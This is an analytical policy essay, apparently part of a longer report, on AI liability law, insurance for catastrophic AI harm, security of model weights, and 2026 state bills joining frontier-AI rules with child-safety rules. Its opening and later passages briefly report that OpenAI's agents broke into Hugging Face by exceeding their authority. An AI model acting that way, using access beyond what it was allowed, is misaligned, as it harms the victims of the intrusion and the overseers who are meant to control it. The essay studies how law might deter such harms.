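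The Hugging Face breach is closer to what Weil has in mind, because agents exceeded their authority and there was an identifiable victim. But a company whose computers have been broken into may prefer to settle privately. A settlement can still deter, since the developer will pay more if it expects a court to award large damages. The public may learn little about the risk, however.

Plaintiffs also have to prove causation, even under strict liability. If a terrorist used a chatbot, several textbooks and a laboratory, the victims would need to show that the chatbot made a real contribution to the attack. Weil thinks a company that published a model's weights could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified the model to build a biological weapon. But if a Chinese laboratory learned from the weights, and the added competition led an American rival to release a dangerous system too soon, he sees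 no plausible case against the company that published them.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, to let people sue AI companies in federal court under product-liability rules. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin presented the bill as part of a bipartisan effort to protect children online. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* cite the deaths of teenagers, but the bill covers AI systems in general and also protects adults and businesses. Its sponsors have therefore used concerns about child safety to propose a much broader law, as supporters of that approach recommend.

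A claimant could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of design includes testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. If a chatbot helped someone carry out an attack, a jury could ask why the developer had not tested for that ability. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the bill partly because it expects liability to make companies consider safety throughout design and development.

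To win a design claim, however, a claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A developer could reply that nobody knows how to build a safer model with similar abilities. The bill drops this requirement when the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but a jury might hesitate to describe a model that way if it was built with the industry's usual methods.

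The bill would also strengthen pre-deployment rules. A court would have to treat a product as defective if it violated a safety statute that addressed the risk at issue, but complying with the statute would not automatically protect the developer. SB 53 mostly regulates what a developer does and publishes, so a developer might argue that it isn't a product-safety statute. A law that required specific tests or safeguards would fit the provision better.

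The bill doesn't solve the main problem with liability for a catastrophe, which is that the companies responsible may be unable to pay. If a developer were insolvent, victims could sue the company that deployed its model, but a hospital or a small software firm couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster either. The bill bars contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so a developer couldn't use them to shift the costs to its customers. But it has no provision for punitive damages and doesn't require insurance. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amounts. The liability provisions apply only after someone has been harmed.

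The bill also has a gap for models used only inside a company. Its definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use, but its tests for a defect apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it. Someone injured by an unreleased model might have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill would mostly leave in place.

Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors of the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. As of June, the bill's latest action was still its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act*.

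Some proposals would instead reduce liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 3444, a separate bill from SB 315. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. For a careless firm that met these conditions, taking the precaution in the example might not reduce the damages it owed. Illinois would get some disclosure, but the bill would remove much of the deterrent against the largest harms.

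### Insurance

Insurance can make developers pay now for the risk of a future disaster. An insurer that might have to pay for the damage has a reason to inspect the developer, demand tests and charge less for a safer model. This works only if the insurer can tell which precautions work. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance may give them less reason to be careful.

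Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. Liability already gives companies some reason to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but this is little help in estimating the price of a catastrophe.

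In the AXRP interview, Weil says insurance policies are usually limited to around $10 billion. If the $50 billion firm added a policy of that size to its own assets, the precaution would save it only $30 million instead of $25 million, even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly. No insurer could sell cover for the full $1 trillion, though such cover would give the firm the right incentive, since the precaution would cut a fair premium from $1 billion to $500 million.

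*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to raise the limit on what developers can pay after a disaster. Developers could jointly own a non-profit insurer, as operators of American nuclear plants do, which would give them a reason to monitor one another's safety. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Both would help, but ten firms worth $50 billion each could raise only $500 billion in total by giving up everything they owned.

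Nuclear power also offers a precedent for capping liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits what they owe after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recommend linking similar caps to safety certification, so that developers have a reason to seek it. Weil rejects the model for AI because nobody knows how to make AI systems of arbitrary ability safe, as engineers can with nuclear plants. In the example, a $10 billion cap would cut the firm's saving from the precaution to $5 million. The threat of damages would then no longer give the firm enough reason to take the precaution, so the certifier would have to insist on it.

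Weil would instead require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor show that it had enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. He was still advocating this in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised his upcoming talk. Weil admits that the requirement is partly advance regulation. It is a pre-deployment rule, and stricter than SB 53 because it could block a release. Someone would also have to measure the model's dangerous capabilities to decide how much insurance it needed.

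### Liability for stolen weights

Developers already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. Liability could also give them a reason to consider the harm a thief might do to others. A developer would probably argue that the thief was to blame, but American courts can hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen and guarded against. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility.

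A developer couldn't defend poor security just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. In a case about stolen model weights, victims could use industry standards, or the security measures in the developer's own SB 53 framework, as evidence of what reasonable care required.

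Tracing an attack to the stolen model may be the hardest part, especially if the thief has modified it. Until the thief uses the weights, only the developer has been injured, so there may be no outside victim to bring the near-miss case that Weil's remedy needs. Foreign intelligence services may also be able to defeat any defence a company can afford. Weil accepts that developers may be unable to stop such attackers, and says that some direct regulation and government help with security may be warranted.

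An extension of Shavell's model also supports regulation when the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, because it can set a standard that corrects for their underestimating the risk. For example, intelligence agencies may know more than a developer about who is trying to steal its weights. Weil's main objection to rules, that nobody knows what to require, also applies less to weight security than to a model's behaviour, because security experts already know how to restrict access to a file and watch for large transfers.

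## What happened when legislatures joined or separated the two

A legislature can order a developer to guard its weights or test its models, instead of relying on the threat of damages to persuade it. In 2026, lawmakers in at least four states tried to pass bills that combined such orders with rules to protect children. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* lists Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. All four bills had failed by June 23, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation.

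The reasons these bills failed matter more than how many failed. The White House intervened against at least two of them, and most state bills on children and chatbots failed that year anyway, so the failures are limited evidence that child safety cannot get frontier rules through a legislature.

### What Utah's HB 286 required

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version his committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. Much like SB 53, it identified those developers by training compute and annual revenue, and the ten matters the plan would have had to cover closely match SB 53's.

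A developer that also ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors would have had to write a second document, a child protection plan. The developer would have had to assess the risk that its chatbot would act toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would also have had to explain how it reduced that risk and how it used outside evaluators.

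The bill does not use the child protection plan to justify the public safety plan. It has no findings, and no provision cites injuries to children as a reason to secure model weights or measure weapons capability. Legislators could have deleted the child protection plan without affecting any duty on catastrophic risk.

The two plans did share enforcement. Both kinds of incident would have had the same 15-day reporting deadline, and both kinds of violation the same penalties, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Employees who reported either danger would have had the same protection from retaliation. One state office can handle both subjects, which is a practical reason to put them in one bill, but shared enforcement doesn't make evidence about one danger apply to the other.

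HB 286's incident-reporting rules were stronger than those in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if it injured nobody. They would also have had to report a loss of control that injured nobody but showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach might have met that test. Neither provision relates to children.

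The Utah bill would have required a child protection plan only from large frontier developers, so a small company with a companion chatbot popular among teenagers would have been exempt. The computing power used to train a model is a poor predictor of whether it will encourage self-harm, and a legislator who began with Sewell Setzer's death would probably not have chosen that threshold. The drafters seem to have started with a frontier bill and added child protection to it. Fiefia told the committee that the plan was a clear addition that other states did not require, according to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026).

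### The hearing and the White House memo

Fiefia still began his argument at the January 27 hearing with a child's death, that of Adam Raine. He said OpenAI had rushed out the model Raine used because a competitor had just released one, and he called this a decision "that put speed and market pressure ahead of safety". Like Miller when he discussed Setzer, Fiefia was arguing from a shared cause, since a company that rushes a chatbot to market may also rush a more dangerous model. This connects the two subjects better than anything in the bill's text does, although no court had found that OpenAI rushed the model or that the model caused Raine's death.

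Fiefia also assured the committee that his bill "doesn't touch development", which was at best half true. The bill would not have set rules for how to build a model, and he had already removed a requirement for an outside audit. But it would have required developers to explain how they secured unreleased models and managed the risks of using them internally.

The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). Most of the supporters who spoke came from groups for parents and children, such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Fiefia presented the bill with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed similar bills in other states.

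Only two speakers opposed HB 286. One of them, Andrew Wood of the industry group TechNet, said that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with technical requirements for frontier models. This is the mismatch argument, made by a group that wanted neither half of the bill. Wood overstates the problem, because HB 286 had a separate definition and plan for each danger. But joining two subjects in one bill is politically risky, since an objection to one half can stop both.

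On February 5, the Utah House "circled" HB 286, holding it on the floor without a vote (FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026)). A week later, in a one-sentence memo to Utah's legislative leaders, the White House said only that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, that the bill was "unfixable" and that it went against the president's AI agenda (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)).

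The House had already stopped work on the bill before the memo, though several accounts treat the memo as the cause of the bill's failure. Earlier phone calls could explain the delay. Axios' *Scoop* cites a source who said White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any change that would make it acceptable to them. Those calls may have begun before February 5 or shortly after it.

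Near the end of the session, Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that HB 286 would probably not get a vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected that the bill would shape a general technology instead of responding to a particular product. Margaret Busse, who oversees the state's AI office, said Utah's role was to regulate how companies deploy AI, as a matter of consumer protection, and to leave its development alone. Her position is close to a16z's distinction between regulating AI's use and regulating its development.

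The session ended on March 6 without a vote on HB 286. Schultz's explanation is good evidence that the frontier half kept the bill from passing, but he had reasons to give a tactful explanation, since he was a legislative leader who had just received a hostile memo from a president of his own party.

A bill about children alone might also have failed in Utah. Fiefia had also sponsored HB 438, which would have stopped chatbots from encouraging self-harm and required them to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The leadership supported it. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* reported that Cullimore thought the Senate was likely to approve it because it focused on consumer protection. It cleared the House while HB 286 was stuck there, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, but Public Citizen lists it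 as failed too.

### Whether child safety was a cover

The bill's backers offered a separate reason for each half, and someone could accept either reason and reject the other. An opinion piece in the Deseret News defends the child protection plan by citing the deaths of Setzer and Raine. For the public safety plan, it cites the AI companies' ambition to build superintelligence and a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, that there was "a nonzero risk" of losing control of it.

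The piece also argues more generally that companies normally test products for safety before selling them, and that digital products have been the only exception. This is the safety-by-design argument again, and it is the only part of the backers' case that covers both plans.

Some parents who had lost children wanted the whole bill. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him videos about it, sent Utah's leaders a letter signed by eight other parents. They called HB 286 one of the most important AI safety bills in the country. DeSerio's complaint is about recommendation algorithms, which HB 286 would not have regulated unless they were part of a large developer's chatbot. Her support is evidence that injured families can see a common problem in several technologies and may back a bill that would not have prevented their own loss.

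*The AI Safety Racket*, an article opposing the bill in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, claims that left-wing activists used children as a pretext to bring AI regulation to Republican states, and calls the child-safety case "window dressing". It alleges that Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before he introduced the bill, and it traces the funding of the bill's supporters to donors in the effective altruism movement. The article mixes these claims with personal attacks on the donors, and its account of the funding needs independent confirmation.

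The Dossier correctly points out that HB 286 applied only to very large developers and resembled SB 53. The same organisation did openly promote similar bills in several states. Wisor appears in the Utah minutes, and his colleague Andrew Doris testified in Nebraska and briefed officials in Tennessee.

HB 286 openly named its public safety plan among the highlighted provisions at the top of the bill, so child protection was not a cover for it. The child protection plan also had real penalties behind it. A fairer criticism is that Fiefia led with a chatbot death when most of his bill dealt with other dangers, and gave the committee little reason to think the death was evidence about them. That criticism would hold even if the funding claims were false, and proof of the funding would not weaken his argument.

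Polls can't show which half of Utah's HB 286 the public wanted. A January survey found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of the bill, but most people will approve of a safety measure when a pollster describes it on its own. In another survey, by the Sutherland Institute, 80% of Utah voters said monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, yet 87% wanted at least some regulation of AI businesses.

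### The executive order's exemption

Fiefia's bill fell under an executive order that President Trump had signed on December 11, 2025. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws.

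The order exempts child safety in only one place. It directs two White House officials to draft a law that would override state AI rules, but not lawful state measures on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. It puts no such limit on the task force or the broadband conditions. The opinion piece in the Deseret News says that both the order and Sacks had ruled out using the new powers against child-safety laws. Sacks may have given that assurance, but the order's exemption covers only the draft law.

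Sponsors of combined bills relied on the exemption anyway. Doris told a Tennessee advisory council that the state's bill qualified because it dealt with child safety and transparency without setting rules for building models. NetChoice, an industry group, replied that the exemption was narrow and that safety plans for catastrophic risks fell "well outside" it.

NetChoice has the better reading. A duty to guard model weights doesn't become a child-safety law because a child protection plan appears in the next section. The exemption therefore gave sponsors of frontier bills a reason to add child-safety provisions, but it also gave opponents an obvious amendment to propose, keeping those provisions and deleting the rest.

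In practice, child-safety provisions gave state AI bills little protection from federal pressure. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the White House contacted the speaker of Florida's House in February about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which included protections for minors. In Missouri, senators held up a bill on AI liability and deepfakes because they feared losing broadband money. Mitchell puts the sum at almost $90 million, while MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* puts it at $900 million.

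Some Republicans opposed frontier rules for reasons other than pressure from Washington. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored Texas's 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that he preferred banning specific uses to regulating "what AI could theoretically do" (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is the argument for regulating demonstrated harm, and Texas acted on it before Trump signed the order.

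### How Nebraska and Tennessee took out the frontier rules

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) came closer than HB 286 to a consumer law. Its opening describes it as an act "relating to consumer protection". It applied to large chatbot providers as well as large frontier developers, so a chatbot company that had never trained a frontier model could still be required to have a child-safety plan. Penalties were up to $1 million per violation for frontier developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers.

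Senator Tanya Storer, the sponsor, cited recent teenage suicides in arguing for the bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. She also said the bill complied with the executive order because the order let states set rules to protect minors. An official from the state Attorney General's office supported the bill, and nobody testified against it at the hearing on February 9.

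In March, the committee voted seven to none to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with language from another senator's bill. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026), the new text would have required chatbot companies to put their users' wellbeing ahead of profit and to use age verification to keep minors away from human-like features. It contained no provisions on weapons, model weights or loss of control.

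This is the most direct case of child-safety rules displacing frontier rules, since they replaced the frontier text in the same bill. The committee didn't explain the change in its statement. MultiState lists Nebraska among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure, but the committee might also have found chatbot rules easier to understand and defend.

The substitute also failed when LB 1083 died on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier, the governor had approved the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, a milder chatbot law that legislators had combined with rules on farm data in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). A state technology association had supported the chatbot part at its hearing because it did not let users sue. Nebraska therefore dropped the frontier duties and the strictest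 chatbot rules, and passed the version that industry could accept.

In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager presented his combined bill, SB 2171, to a committee on March 24 with stories of families harmed by companion chatbots. On April 7 he told colleagues that the White House had called that morning. He then offered an amendment, "at the suggestion of the White House", that cut parts of the bill to focus it on child safety and reporting.

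Accounts differ on how much of the frontier half remained. MultiState says the amendment removed the rules for frontier models. But a week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described a bill that still required safety plans for catastrophic risks, though it defined those risks more narrowly and required only public summaries of developers' practices. StateScoop may have been describing the House version or an earlier draft, since the two chambers amended the bill separately.

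Tennessee's House passed its version 94 to 0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (2026) lists that version as dead on April 24. The bill failed even though it had been cut to please the White House. Tennessee did enact two separate chatbot laws in 2026, one of which makes it illegal to train a chatbot to be manipulative.

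### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois reached the opposite result. Its combined bill failed, and so did four bills on chatbots alone, including one that had passed the state Senate. But the legislature passed SB 315, which addresses catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*.

The combined bill, unlike Utah's, stated its reasons. One finding in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly justifies incident reporting as a way for the government to learn of advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. This argument is about catastrophic risk and would work equally well in a bill with no child-safety provisions.

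Connecticut is the only state whose 2026 law covers both subjects. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety", on May 27, according to WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law* (2026). Its 39 sections address chatbots, frontier developers, social media and software that employers use to make decisions about staff.

The law's provisions on frontier models are limited. From October 1, 2026, developers may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and from 2027 the larger developers must provide an anonymous way to report them. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, notes that the law requires no safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports. The law could help the state learn of a danger if an employee notices it and decides to speak up.

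The table compares these states with California and New York, which passed the two kinds of law separately.

| State | Combined bill | Frontier law | Chatbot law protecting minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None among the main laws | SB 53 (2025) | SB 243 (2025), SB 1119 (2026) |
| New York | None among the main laws | RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | S9051B (2026) |
| Illinois | Failed | SB 315 (2026) | Bills failed in 2026 |
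| Connecticut | SB 5 (2026) | Whistleblower rules within SB 5 | Chatbot rules within SB 5 |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 failed | None | Part of LB 525 (2026) |
| Tennessee | SB 2171 failed | None | Two laws (2026) |
| Utah | HB 286 failed | None | HB 438 failed |

### Preemption and the federal bills

Congress could undo much of this by overriding state law. The White House's National AI Policy Framework, published in March 2026, urged Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. StateScoop notes that the framework again exempted some state laws that protect children. States could then keep many of their chatbot laws, but SB 53 could be overridden.

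Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes it as mainly about children's online safety and copyright, and as a step toward the White House's goal of preempting state AI laws. Blackburn told The Daily Signal that Trump had asked her to write it.

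Senator Marsha Blackburn's argument for the bill is a version of safety by design. In her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that companies that sell plane tickets, coffee pots and medicines owe their customers a duty of care, and that only Big Tech does not. Her first examples of harm are of social media exposing children to sexual abuse, drug dealers and pro-suicide material. Like other consumer arguments, hers applies better to a child who talks to a chatbot than to a bystander killed by an attacker using stolen model weights.

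ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026) objects that Blackburn's duties of care are ill-defined and would discourage innovation. ITIF wants Congress to separate AI governance from the debate over online safety. Defenders of the mismatch argument want the same separation, but because they fear that a children's bill would leave out frontier risks.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that removed the duty of care for online platforms and added broad language to stop states from enforcing laws that conflict with it, according to The Daily Signal. These changes weakened protection for children but had little effect on frontier law, because SB 53 does not conflict with rules for social media. In June 2026, however, talks in Congress paired children's bills with a more general preemption of state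 AI laws. A legislator who wanted the protections for children might then have to accept the loss of state frontier rules.

The draft Great American AI Act would let states regulate how people and businesses use AI but reserve regulation of its development for the federal government. SB 243 would mostly fall under state authority, because it governs how chatbots interact with users. SB 53's duties on capability assessments, weight security and internal use would fall under federal authority.

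Some child-safety laws could also count as rules on AI development. SB 1119 requires an assessment before a company offers a new companion chatbot, and a developer might call that a rule on development. Tennessee's ban on training a manipulative chatbot is one by any ordinary reading. A law that stops states from regulating development could therefore also remove some protections for children that its drafters meant to leave in place.

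What states would lose matters less if Congress passes its own frontier rules. The Frontier Act includes a power to pause a dangerous model, which no state has claimed. Senate negotiators also considered a duty of care and a power to block releases. A federal power of that kind would be stricter than anything in SB 53 and would face all the measurement problems that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

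Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed testing before release much earlier, without relying on child-safety arguments. Their September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states.

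The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act brought Hawley's bills to three, each addressing a different problem. He used children's deaths to argue for these two, which dealt with injuries to users. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously. We can't infer from that vote how the same senators would have voted on a bill that also contained the Energy Department's tests.

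### Whether joining the two made the difference

The failure of all four combined bills is weak evidence that combining the subjects prevents a bill from passing, because other bills on children and chatbots often failed too. Excluding the combined bills, Public Citizen's tracker shows 11 measures on children and chatbots enacted in 2026 and 47 that had failed by June 23, a failure rate of about 81%. If each combined bill had the same chance of failing, all four would fail about 43% of the time (0.81⁴). This calculation treats the bills as independent, which they were not.

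The pattern in the table also follows party lines. Republicans dominate the legislatures of Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, where the White House had the most influence and no frontier law passed. Democrats control the other four states, which all have at least some rules for frontier developers. Party control and federal pressure could explain the whole difference, even if the children's provisions changed no votes.

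Illinois is the closest case to a fair test, because its legislature rejected a combined bill and passed a frontier bill, SB 315, in the same session. This suggests frontier rules did not need child-safety provisions to pass there. But the combined bill may have failed only because its supporters chose to focus on SB 315.

Child safety won frontier bills a hearing they might not otherwise have had. Parents' groups filled the list of speakers in Utah, nobody opposed LB 1083 at its hearing, and Tennessee's House voted unanimously for a combined bill. None of this support produced a law requiring a developer to assess catastrophic risks. Connecticut's combined law has gone furthest, by protecting whistleblowers, but its frontier rules were a small part of a very broad act.

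The evidence that child safety displaced frontier rules is stronger, but it doesn't fit Leicht's explanation. He expects a narrow law to pass first and then reduce the pressure for a broader one. Nebraska's committee removed the frontier duties in March, before the state had enacted any chatbot law that year, and Yager cut his bill on the day the White House called. In both states, legislators gave up the frontier provisions and kept the children's provisions. A frontier bill that didn't mention children would probably have met the same opposition, and might never have reached a committee.

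In California, Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI law, two weeks before SB 243, the chatbot law, so the chatbot law could not have reduced the pressure for the frontier law. The frontier law also had its own history, including the veto of SB 1047 and the expert report that followed.

All of these state decisions except New York's chatbot law and California's laws of September 2026 came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The legislators who rejected HB 286 for going beyond protecting children had no such breach to consider. Supporters of frontier rules can now cite that breach, so they have less need to rely on incidents involving children.

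The midterm elections of November 2026 came later still, so they cannot explain any of the state votes. They matter more for the federal bills, because any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again with new members. Fiefia also plans to start again in Utah. He told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.
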